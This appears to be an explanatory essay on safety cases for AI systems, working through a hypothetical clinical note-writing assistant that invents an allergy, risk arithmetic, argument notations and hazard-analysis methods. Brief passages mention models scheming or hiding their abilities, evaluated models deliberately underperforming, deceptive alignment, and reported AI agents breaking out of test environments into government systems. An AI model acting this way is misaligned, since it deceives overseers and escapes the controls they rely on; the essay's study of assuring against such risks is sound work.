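# From model failures to real-world harm in AI safety cases

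## Safety cases and the chain from model failure to harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the case. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument, and a regulator or a company board decides whether the system may go into service. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have worked this way for decades, and since 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been trying to do the same for AI models.

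Safety cases for AI are difficult to make because tests of AI models mostly measure behaviour, such as how often a model invents a fact or refuses a reasonable request, while a safety case has to support a conclusion about injury, loss or catastrophe. Whether a model's failure leads to harm also depends on other people, other software and luck. A colleague may spot the invented fact, it may sit in a file that nobody opens again, or somebody may act on it.

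### Where safety cases came from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which all of this holds. The objectives must concern outcomes, because a system can be designed to the standard and put through the best available tests and still hurt people. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

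The approach grew out of accidents. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of six UK industries, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) describe how a fire at Britain's Windscale reactor in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959. That Act and its 1965 revision introduced licences for nuclear sites and a duty to produce a safety case. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 led to the same duty offshore. The railways followed in 1994, during privatisation, and military procurement in 1996. Before this, regulators mostly wrote technical rules and checked that firms obeyed them. A firm could comply without anyone understanding how its particular plant might kill someone. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets the goal and the operator has to show how it has met it.

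Lists of industries that use safety cases usually include aviation, but only part of the industry uses them. Sujan and colleagues point out that aircraft certification does not require a safety case, yet that side of the industry has extremely low accident rates. They also found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit, which is a decent reason but not evidence that it works. The official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft seriously criticised both the construction and the assessment of safety cases. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, which is some evidence in their favour, although practitioners are judging a method they use themselves.

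Medicine came late to safety cases. In guidance announced in the Federal Register (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to a patient at a set rate, include a safety assurance case when they submit a new or modified pump for review. In England, the health software standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 call for a clinical safety case, which has to argue from the product's risks in its clinical setting and can't just list the technical standards it meets. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes the difference. The law firm Ashfords advises in *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* that DCB0129 applies to AI note-writing tools whether or not they count as medical devices. But three in four digital tools that influence patient care in a typical NHS trust do not demonstrate compliance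 with minimum legal or clinical safety requirements, according to *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, a presentation from BCS, the British professional body for computing.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in 2024, and Buhl and colleagues followed that October. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing severe risks. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) addressed the especially hard subject of models that hide their abilities and covertly pursue their own aims.

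Frontier AI still lacks full safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star we are building towards". It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward on the most capable models) continues. It also concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

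The attention to training partly answers a complaint from Feakins and colleagues. They argue that most proposed safety cases for AI are made at the point of release and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

### One invented allergy

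NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes products, often called ambient scribes, that convert speech into structured notes and letters. Suppose one of them listens to a consultation and writes "allergic to penicillin" in the doctor's notes for a patient who has no such allergy and never mentioned one.

A failure mode is a distinct way a model's output or action can be wrong. The failure mode here is confabulation, which is output stated as fact that neither the source material nor the world supports. Many papers call it hallucination. In the reverse error, omission, the patient does report a penicillin allergy but the note leaves it out.

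Two further failure modes concern how the assistant responds to requests. Declining to write up a consultation because the patient described an overdose is a wrongful refusal, while agreeing to record an examination that the doctor never carried out is wrongful compliance. A refusal can lead to harm even though it produces no false text, depending on what the doctor does next. For example, the doctor may type the note from memory at the end of a long day and make mistakes.

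None of these failures is yet a harm. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* notes that the standard lists incorrect information as an example of a hazard, and that this confuses manufacturers because incorrect information can injure someone only if somebody acts on it.

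In the example, the false allergy is the hazard. Once the doctor signs the note and the allergy enters the patient's record, the patient is in a hazardous situation, because the next prescriber will probably believe it. The harm is the resulting injury. The patient develops pneumonia, receives a second-choice antibiotic that works less well, and ends up in intensive care. The whole sequence is a harm pathway. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

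The meaning of "hazard" varies between fields. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses it for a situation that could lead to harm, such as a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump, which is closer to what ISO 14971 calls a hazardous situation.

### The chain as arithmetic

For a single failure mode, the pathway reduces to a product of four numbers:

$$\text{expected harms} = N \times f \times m \times h$$

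Here $N$ is the number of uses, $f$ the failure rate per use, $m$ the share of failures that nobody catches in time, and $h$ the chance that an uncaught failure ends in harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hospital group produces 100,000 notes a year, the assistant records a nonexistent allergy in one note per thousand, doctors miss 60% of these errors when they check the notes, and one in fifty of the missed errors eventually leads to an injury. Each year's notes would then contain 100 false allergies, of which 60 would remain in patients' records and cause an expected 1.2 injuries.

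The multiplication is valid only if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. So $m$ has to be the share of invented allergies that doctors miss, not their miss rate for errors in general, because a doctor who catches nine typing errors in ten may catch far fewer plausible-looking allergies. Likewise, $h$ has to describe the false entries that doctors missed, which are probably the more believable ones. If $f$ and $m$ come from studies of different kinds of error, the result doesn't apply to any real hospital.

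Harms also differ in gravity. To allow for this, give each failure mode $i$ a severity weight $s_i$ for the harm it typically causes, and add up:

$$\text{severity-weighted harm} = N \sum_i f_i \, m_i \, h_i \, s_i$$

ISO 14971 divides the same chain more coarsely, into two probabilities. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm. Their product is the probability of harm. According to a question in *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a thread on a forum for regulatory professionals, the split appears in Annex C of the 2019 edition, and device companies have conventionally used a single figure.

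If the hazardous situation begins when the false allergy enters the record, then P1 is $f \times m$, or 0.0006 per note, and P2 is $h$, or 0.02. Their product over 100,000 notes is again 1.2. An analyst could instead start the hazardous situation later, when a prescriber opens the record, and this would move some of the probability from P2 to P1 without changing the total. (The standard won't bind every scribe. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* confirms device status for products that are intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions, and a tool that only writes notes may fall outside. The split is useful either way.)

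A guest column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) describes two mistakes that device makers commonly make with these quantities. One is to treat the probability of a failure as the probability of a hazardous situation, which in the example means ignoring that doctors check notes. The other is to assume that every hazardous situation ends in harm. Both mistakes are easy to repeat with AI, because a benchmark score for confabulation is at best an estimate of $f$ and does not measure the two factors after it.

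Those two factors are harder to estimate. A practitioner in another forum discussion, *Probability of occurrence*, remarks that P1 is difficult to estimate in practice and that analysts usually give a single figure when they should give a statistical distribution. The 1.2 above should also be a distribution. If $m$ could plausibly lie anywhere between 30% and 90%, the expected harms range from 0.6 to 1.8, even with $h$ held fixed.

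Since $f$ is only one factor among four, a model that fails more often can still be the safer one. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the hospital group compares two products. Product A writes fluent notes in which an invented allergy looks like any other line. Product B invents allergies three times as often, but it prints the patient's supporting words beside each allergy, so an invented one stands out because it has nothing beside it.

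| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Invented allergies per 1,000 notes | 1 | 3 |
| Invented allergies per year | 100 | 300 |
| Share that doctors miss | 60% | 5% |
| False entries left in records | 60 | 15 |
| Chance that a false entry causes harm | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected harms | 1.2 | 0.3 |

A confabulates a third as often as B, but B causes a quarter as much harm in the hospital. This result depends heavily on the doctors, because B keeps its advantage only while they miss fewer than one in five of its confabulations. If they stop reading the right-hand column after a few months, A becomes the less harmful of the two.

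Severity can reverse a ranking too. Suppose product C never invents an allergy but leaves out a real one in one note per two thousand, and otherwise has the same figures as A. It fails half as often as A and causes half as many harms, 0.6 from a year's notes. But a patient with an unrecorded allergy may receive a drug that could kill them. If that harm weighs ten times as much as the typical harm from an invented allergy, C scores 6 and A scores 1.2. The factor of ten is a value judgement that cannot be measured by testing the model.

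### One application or a model for everything

The arithmetic above assumed a known product in a known hospital. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that safety can only be assessed under an assumption like this, because hazards lie in a system's environment. For example, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. On this view, a general-purpose language model is a component, and whoever builds the application around it is responsible for identifying hazards.

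McDermid and colleagues call this kind of assessment "downstream" safety, and the assessment of the general model "upstream" safety. They give the example of a humanoid robot, which poses quite different risks to frail residents in a care home and to maintenance staff in a factory. Assessing a component apart from its use is possible in principle, and the car industry has a procedure for it, but they have found it difficult even for an electric motor. A vehicle might have one motor per wheel or a single one on the rear axle, and the analyst has to work through every possible arrangement. A language model with an open-ended set of uses is far harder to assess this way, because each use has its own $m$ and $h$, and the model's developer will not know most of them.

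Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly responded by narrowing the claim to catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a safety case for a model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument, supported largely by tests of dangerous capabilities, is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim it would be sufficient. The approach is attractive because, if the model cannot cause a catastrophe, nobody has to estimate what happens after a failure in thousands of unknown settings.

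Testing for capabilities loosens the link between what is tested and any particular harm. McDermid and colleagues note that the capability thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework are neither hazards nor failure modes in the traditional sense. A model that can acquire resources and run extra copies of itself might use them to do great damage, or it might use them for something harmless, such as producing pictures of cats.

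A focus on catastrophe also leaves out much ordinary harm. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a well-established hazard, such as a badly specified goal, should count only when it causes harm on that scale. Bloomfield and Rushby want frontier safety work to include confabulation in everyday products, since companies may now use frontier models in them instead of custom-built systems.

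The invented allergy falls into this gap. It is far too small for a frontier safety case, so responsibility for it falls to the scribe's maker, who often can't inspect or retrain the underlying model. Bloomfield and Rushby ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to the people building on it. For the scribe, a useful claim would be a confabulation rate for clinical conversation, measured under stated conditions and updated whenever the model changes. That would give the scribe's maker a starting value for $f$, but the values of $m$ and $h$ would still have to come from the clinics.

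## Stating the claim and laying out the argument

A safety case starts from its top-level claim, the statement that the rest of the case has to support. "The note-writing assistant is safe" is a poor top-level claim because almost nothing that happens in a clinic could refute it. If a patient were harmed, the maker could reply that no product is perfectly safe, or that the doctor had misused it.

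A testable claim settles five things in advance: which harm counts and how severe it must be, which system the claim covers, who will use it and where, for how long, and what standard makes the risk acceptable. For the hypothetical hospital group, it might read:

> This claim covers notes that doctors in the group's adult outpatient clinics write during 2027 using version 4 of the assistant with its review screen switched on. The expected number of injuries needing treatment caused by errors in these notes is at most ten per 100,000 notes, however late the injuries occur.

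### The parts of a top-level claim

A claim about "injuries needing treatment" leaves out distress, wasted appointments and leaks of private information. A maker can reasonably narrow the claim like this, so long as readers can see what it excludes. Vague wording, such as Google DeepMind's undefined "severe harm", is worse because a reviewer can't tell which outcomes would refute the claim.

The claim uses the word "expected" because the number of such rare injuries varies by chance. If the true rate were eight per 100,000 notes and injuries occurred independently, a year with 100,000 notes would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of more than ten injuries. A promise about the actual count would therefore be broken in some years even if the product's true rate were within the limit.

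The system could be the bare language model or the whole product, including its tools, memory and filters. The difference is large for the assistant, because the review screen changes how many errors doctors catch, and a version that could also send prescriptions to the pharmacy might bypass a human check altogether. The version number matters too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that suppliers can update a model without notice, leaving the application's maker with evidence about a model that no longer runs. A safety case for the model itself would help application makers, but frontier developers do not currently make these available, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.

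The claim also covers only adult outpatient clinics, but a doctor may well take the assistant to a children's ward. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by requiring one supporting claim that the system stays sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and another that it stays sufficiently safe outside it. For the assistant, the second claim might be that it won't start unless the appointment system shows an adult outpatient visit.

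The period a claim covers is easy to get wrong. Barrett and colleagues work through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Their top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The difficulties they discuss include that the AI might become more capable within the three months, and that its code stays in robots the company has already shipped. The second difficulty also applies to the assistant, since a false allergy recorded in December could injure somebody years later. The example claim therefore counts notes written in 2027 rather than injuries suffered that year.

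A time limit can also leave unclear what happens when it expires. One reader of *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* asked whether a one-year limit meant that the developer would withdraw or update the system after a year, or only made the analysis easier. If nobody has to renew the argument in January 2028, the assistant will stay in use without a current one.

### What makes a risk acceptable

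The example claim uses an absolute limit. So does Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which limits the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths to one in ten million. The robotics company's limit comes to roughly 4 in 10,000 per year, about 4,000 times higher, but the two limits cover such different harms that neither is obviously stricter.

Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company that wants to sell the product has an interest in where the threshold is set. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The committee concludes that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

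An absolute limit on risk is useful only if the evidence can show whether it is met. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) decline to set a numerical limit on acceptable cyber risk. They argue that tying test scores to one would imply more precision than current methods can deliver. They admit that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

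The second standard is that the system should be no worse than current human practice. This avoids having to decide from scratch how many injuries are tolerable, but it requires measuring how often people make mistakes today. Suppose the assistant causes eight expected injuries per 100,000 notes, which is within the limit of ten. It also passes the second standard if doctors' own typed notes cause twelve, but fails if they cause six.

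Habli and colleagues describe a satellite wildfire-detection system that uses both standards. Its designers set an absolute requirement that it identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument images in the area of interest. For false alarms, they required only a rate no higher than the existing alert service's, which averaged 52 a month.

Being close to human practice is a weaker result than being no worse than it. In another of their examples, engineers trained a model to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The first version recommended a large change between consecutive doses in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made such changes in 3% of the same cases. After the engineers added a penalty for sudden changes and retrained the model, its rate fell to 8%, a big improvement but still nearly three times the clinicians'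 rate. The model's rate also counts hazardous recommendations, not injuries, so the comparison would need the later links of the chain to support a claim about patients.

Comparing a product only with its previous version can also hide a gradual increase in harm. Lee and colleagues propose a reusable argument for updates, in which the maker shows no statistically significant degradation from the prior version or an alternative system. If each of ten updates raises the injury rate by 5%, and each test is too small to detect that change, every update passes but the rate ends up 63% higher. Comparing each version with the original practice would avoid most of this.

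The third standard, no significant increase in risk over existing tools, is common in arguments about misuse. Attackers already have search engines and hacking manuals, so Goemans and colleagues ask whether a model adds significantly to cyber risk. This standard makes sense for information that is freely available, but a model that makes no attacker more skilled could still let the same attackers work faster or hit more targets. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template doesn't yet account for this and list it as a subject for further research.

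In addition to limits like these, UK safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Feakins and colleagues explain that a risk owner may stop reducing a risk once the cost of doing more becomes grossly disproportionate to the gain. A maker who could cheaply halve the eight expected injuries would therefore have to do so, even though eight already meets the limit. Feakins and colleagues also think ALARP helps with existential risks, where even a negligible probability multiplied by an apparently infinite severity gives an infinite risk, whatever the developer does. ALARP at least directs attention to which precautions are worth taking, but I doubt that "grossly disproportionate" has a clear meaning when the possible loss has no upper bound.

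### Two notations, warrants and defeaters

Most safety case writers draw the argument as a diagram. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses three main elements. Claims are statements that are true or false, evidence is the data or documents at the bottom of the diagram, and arguments are the steps that connect them.

Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, "the assistant's errors rarely injure patients" becomes one claim per failure mode. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, "the assistant rarely invents allergies in our clinics" becomes "the assistant rarely invented allergies in our test".

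Each step needs a warrant to be valid, a stated reason why the lower claims or the evidence support the claim above. The decomposition is valid only if the list of failure modes is complete, and the substitution only if the test consultations resemble the real ones. In CAE, the author attaches the warrant to the argument as a side-claim, which may need its own evidence.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six building blocks and corresponds roughly to CAE as follows.

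| Role in the argument | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Statement to support | Claim | Goal |
| Step from lower statements to higher ones | Argument | Strategy |
| Data, test result or document | Evidence | Solution |
| Warrant | Side-claim | Justification or assumption |
| Definitions and setting | No separate symbol in the basic form | Context |

Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. GSN also has useful extensions for large arguments, and Habli and colleagues use symbols for modules not yet filled in and black squares that point to a separate argument about how much confidence a step deserves. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.

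A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would invalidate a step in the argument. "The test recordings came from actors in a quiet room, and our clinics are noisy" is a defeater because someone can check it, whereas "The test might be unrepresentative" is too general to be much use. The author can answer the doubt about noise with new evidence, change the product, or narrow the top-level claim to quiet rooms. If none of these works, the doubt should stay in the diagram where the reviewer will see it.

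A bad argument can look tidy in either notation. Barrett and colleagues worry that, because AI can now draft safety documents, a coherent-looking case is no longer evidence that anyone understands it. They propose that whoever approves a system should also show they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and use it to make predictions. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on a decision-maker.

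### An argument for the note-writing assistant

The top-level claim allows ten expected injuries per 100,000 notes. The first step divides that allowance among the failure modes, for example two injuries for invented allergies, two for other confabulations, four for omissions, one for wrongful refusals and one for wrongful compliance. The warrant for this step is that the list is complete and that errors don't make each other worse. One defeater is a note that both omits a patient's asthma and invents an allergy to the usual treatment for it.

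Each failure mode then needs its own branch, with one sub-claim for each link in the chain. The branch for invented allergies could look like this, again with made-up figures.

| Link | Sub-claim | Evidence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Doctors will use the assistant for the kinds of consultation that the tests covered | Last year's appointment records | Next year's clinics will resemble last year's |
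| Failure | At most 1 note in 1,000 contains an invented allergy | Clinicians compare a sample of notes with recordings | The sample matches the operational profile, and the same version stays in service |
| Catching | Doctors miss at most 70% of invented allergies | A study in which doctors check notes containing planted allergies | Planted errors resemble real ones, and doctors check as carefully on an ordinary day |
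| Consequence | At most 1 missed entry in 40 leads to an injury needing treatment | Follow-up of patients with false allergies in older records | The assistant's false entries are no more dangerous than older ones |

The operational profile is the mix of users, inputs and settings in a system's real use, and how often each occurs. Several of these warrants concern transfer, which is how far a test result holds in deployment.

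Multiplying the upper limits for 100,000 notes gives 100 invented allergies, 70 of them missed, and 1.75 expected injuries, just under the allowance of two. The multiplication also depends on a warrant, the earlier condition that all the rates describe the same errors. That condition fails if the planted allergies are easier to spot than the ones the assistant invents. The number of notes cancels out of a rate, but the first row still matters because the other rows provide no evidence about clinics where nobody ran a test.

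The margin is thin. If doctors actually miss 90% of invented allergies, the branch yields 2.25 expected injuries and fails, even if the test of the model is perfectly accurate. The maker can produce most of the evidence for the second row on its own but needs the hospital's help for the rest, especially for the last row, where somebody has to follow patients for months or years.

### How published templates connect tests to harm

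The template by Goemans and colleagues, written jointly by the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute, instead uses an inability argument for hacking. Buhl and colleagues sketched the same kind of argument for catastrophes.

The developer first divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, it lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer argues that only the easiest risk models need close examination, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning seems shaky to me, because tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for AI models.

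Nobody can run the infrastructure attack as a test, so the next step in the argument uses proxy tasks instead. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver finds a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests the ability to find weaknesses and another tests the ability to exploit them. Evaluators also need baseline scores from non-experts and more skilled "cybersecurity apprentices" using internet search alone. The model passes if non-experts who use it still score below the apprentice baseline.

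The last step of the argument goes from the proxy tasks to the evaluation results. Evaluators can run the model by itself, give it occasional human help, or study people who use it. A low score is good evidence only if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability, so the developer has to argue that they used strong prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The defeaters Goemans and colleagues note include that commercial pressure might lead evaluators to pick tasks the model fails, and that a hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators.

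An inability argument is reasonable for weak models. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* warns that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds. By November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was describing AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Developers of the strongest models probably now also need arguments about safeguards.

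The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") starts from the setting and works towards the model. Its first layer is ethical and concerns whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are equitably distributed. An assistant that made fewer errors on average but more for patients with strong accents might meet the injury limit but fail this ethical test. The next layer covers hazards in the whole system and the safety requirements derived from them. A further layer contains the argument that the AI model meets those requirements, with separate modules for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

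The sepsis example follows this order. The engineers began with a clinical hazard, a sudden dose change, and derived a change to the model's training from it. This order gives every test a traceable reason. The cyber template does so only for attacks that somebody has already imagined. But Habli and colleagues supply only the structure of a safety case. For general-purpose models, they mostly redraw Clymer and colleagues' capability-based argument in GSN, and they call for more case studies on actual systems.

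Lee and colleagues classify types of claim, argument and evidence based on a review of 112 studies, and assemble them into four patterns. The patterns address hazards that emerge only during testing, tasks with no correct answer to compare against, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on several thresholds.

Their case study applies the second pattern to government tenders, where two people normally score each bid. A pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two humans, both below the acceptance threshold of 5%. The designers did not train the model on past decisions because that would have inflated agreement.

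Lee and colleagues conclude that the AI-based process can be "safely adopted". I think the evidence supports much less. It suggests that the AI is about as consistent with a human as another human is, but two reviewers who share a bias will agree with each other while treating a bidder unfairly. A real tender may also contain tricks that a synthetic one lacks, and the difference of 0.2 percentage points is tiny for 200 cases. A claim about harm would need a warrant linking disagreement to bad contracts.

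### The March 2026 criticism and the replies to it

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that work on frontier safety cases uses the name of an established method but not enough of its practice. (Habli is an author of both this paper and the BIG argument.) Buhl, Clymer and their colleagues justify safety cases partly by their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification no longer holds if developers drop the techniques those industries use.

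Besides the focus on release, they object to dividing the argument into pieces, such as a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. They also reject a suggestion, which they find in work by Hilton and colleagues, that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that a more capable system probably needs a safer organisation around it.

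They also find the analysis of hazards thin. Safety engineers normally identify hazards, try to eliminate them, reduce the risk from those that remain, and record who accepts the risk that is left. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But those percentages are failure rates from behavioural tests, which are not enough on their own to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

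Defenders have decent answers to some of these criticisms. Goemans and colleagues said from the outset that their template covered deployment decisions and was only a proof of concept. They also suggest using established hazard-analysis methods to check that a developer has found all the major risks. The AI Security Institute said that a full case would also need arguments about safety culture and staff training. It has also described a safety case that evolves throughout development, which engineers could consult when making decisions such as whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing from a bank.

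A deeper reply is that established practice assumes knowledge that AI developers lack. Engineers specify what an aircraft component should do before they build it. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Frontier safety cases therefore have to rely more heavily on evaluations than aircraft safety cases do, but this doesn't make the evaluations any more informative about harm.

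These replies leave one specific objection unanswered. The cyber template includes the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and Feakins and colleagues point out that it links this claim directly to evidence, without arguing that the evidence supports it. The evidence consists of monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline. Those measures could limit the damage from a novel attack, but they don't show that the risk is absent. The missing warrant is that the developer would notice and stop an attack before it did unacceptable harm. Goemans and colleagues themselves list two defeaters for this warrant: harm might outpace the response, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

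The critics' worked example also has gaps. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and the example covers deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Feakins and colleagues organise the controls by development, deployment and post-deployment, which improves on a case made only at release. But the goal has no time limit or numerical threshold, and the evidence comes from published research on various systems. A developer who adopted the structure would still have to work out how each hazard could lead to a catastrophe, and how likely each step was.

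## Tracing how a model failure could lead to harm

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could hurt someone. The safety case for the note-writing assistant started from one given pathway: the assistant invents an allergy, a doctor misses the error, and a later prescriber acts on it. An analyst who starts with only a product and a hospital has to find that pathway, and any others that matter, before anyone can quantify them.

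Safety engineers use several methods for this, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

| Method | Starting point | Suits a language model when |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | A failure of one part | The model has one job in a known product |
| Fault tree | A harm or hazardous event | The harm could also have causes outside the model |
| Event tree | One failure that has already happened | Several people or checks could still stop it |
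| HAZOP | A flow of material or information | Nobody has a full list of failure modes yet |
| STPA | Losses, and whoever controls the system | The model takes actions, or harm could occur with every part working |

### Forward from the failure, backward from the harm

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system and how each could fail. For each failure mode, they work out the immediate effect, the effect on the whole system, the likely causes, and how the failure might be caught in time. They usually then rank the failure modes by severity and likelihood. For example, the assistant might leave a reported allergy out of the note. The note looks complete, and the next prescriber sees no warning. The likely cause is two people talking at once, and the doctor might notice the gap when reading the note.

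Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works for the assistant because analysts can describe a wrong note and know who will receive it. For a general chatbot, they would have to list the effects separately for each use. FMEA also covers failures one at a time, so it tends to miss harms that occur only when two failures combine.

A fault tree works backward from a harm. The analyst puts the harm at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. Suppose the harm is that a patient receives a drug they are allergic to. The allergy must be missing from the record AND the prescriber must fail to ask about it. The allergy could be missing because the assistant omitted it and the doctor didn't notice, OR because the patient never mentioned it, OR because an old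 record never reached the hospital. The last two causes would remain even if the assistant made no errors.

The probabilities at an AND gate can be multiplied only if the causes are independent. Suppose the hospital adds a second AI model to check the first one's notes. The first omits an allergy in one note per thousand, and the second misses one omission in ten. If their errors were independent, an omission would go uncaught in one note per 10,000. But if both models tend to make errors on the same mumbled speech, the second might miss half of the first's omissions, and the rate would be one in 2,000. Engineers call a shared weakness like this a common cause. McDermid and colleagues warn that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations.

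An event tree starts from a single failure and splits at each barrier, meaning any person, rule or piece of software that could stop the failure from leading to harm. In the hypothetical hospital group, doctors miss 60 of the 100 invented allergies each year. Suppose one in five of the affected patients later needs penicillin, half of their prescribers accept the entry without asking, and the second-choice drug fails badly in one case in five.

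| Where the pathway ends | Cases per year |
|---|---|
| The doctor deletes the allergy before signing | 40 |
| The patient never needs penicillin | 48 |
| The prescriber asks the patient and disregards the entry | 6 |
| The second-choice drug works well enough | 4.8 |
| The patient suffers an injury | 1.2 |

The total is still 1.2 injuries, because the three new fractions multiply to the earlier one in fifty. The tree is more useful than the single fraction because it shows the hospital where it could intervene. Having every prescriber ask about the allergy would prevent most of these injuries without any change to the model.

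### HAZOP and STPA

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies a fixed list of guide words to each flow through a system. For each guide word, the team asks whether the flow could deviate in that way, why, and with what consequences. McDermid and colleagues list the guide words "omission", "commission", "too much", and "other than".

When information flows from a consultation into a note, omission could be a missing allergy and commission an invented one. "Too much" could be a four-page note that the doctor stops reading halfway, and "other than" could be a real allergy in the wrong patient's record. An analyst who began with confabulations and refusals could easily miss the four-page note. But the method requires analysts to define the intended behaviour so that they can identify deviations from it. McDermid and colleagues point out that this behaviour is much easier to specify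 for a conventional system with a narrow scope than for a general-purpose model.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) drops the assumption that something has to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that accidents in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that are working correctly. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

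1. Name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what they control, and what feedback they receive.
3. Ask whether each command could be unsafe because nobody gives it, because somebody gives it when it causes a hazard, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts for the wrong duration.
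4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur.

One such command in the clinic is the doctor's signature on a note. If the doctor never signs, the next clinic may not see the note at all. The doctor could also sign a note that contains a false allergy, or correct the note only after another prescriber has used it. The doctor's review could also end too early, though duration doesn't apply to the signature itself. The fourth stage is to work out why a doctor would sign a false note. The doctor could do so without breaking a rule, perhaps because appointments last only ten minutes or because doctors never hear which of their signed notes turned out to be wrong.

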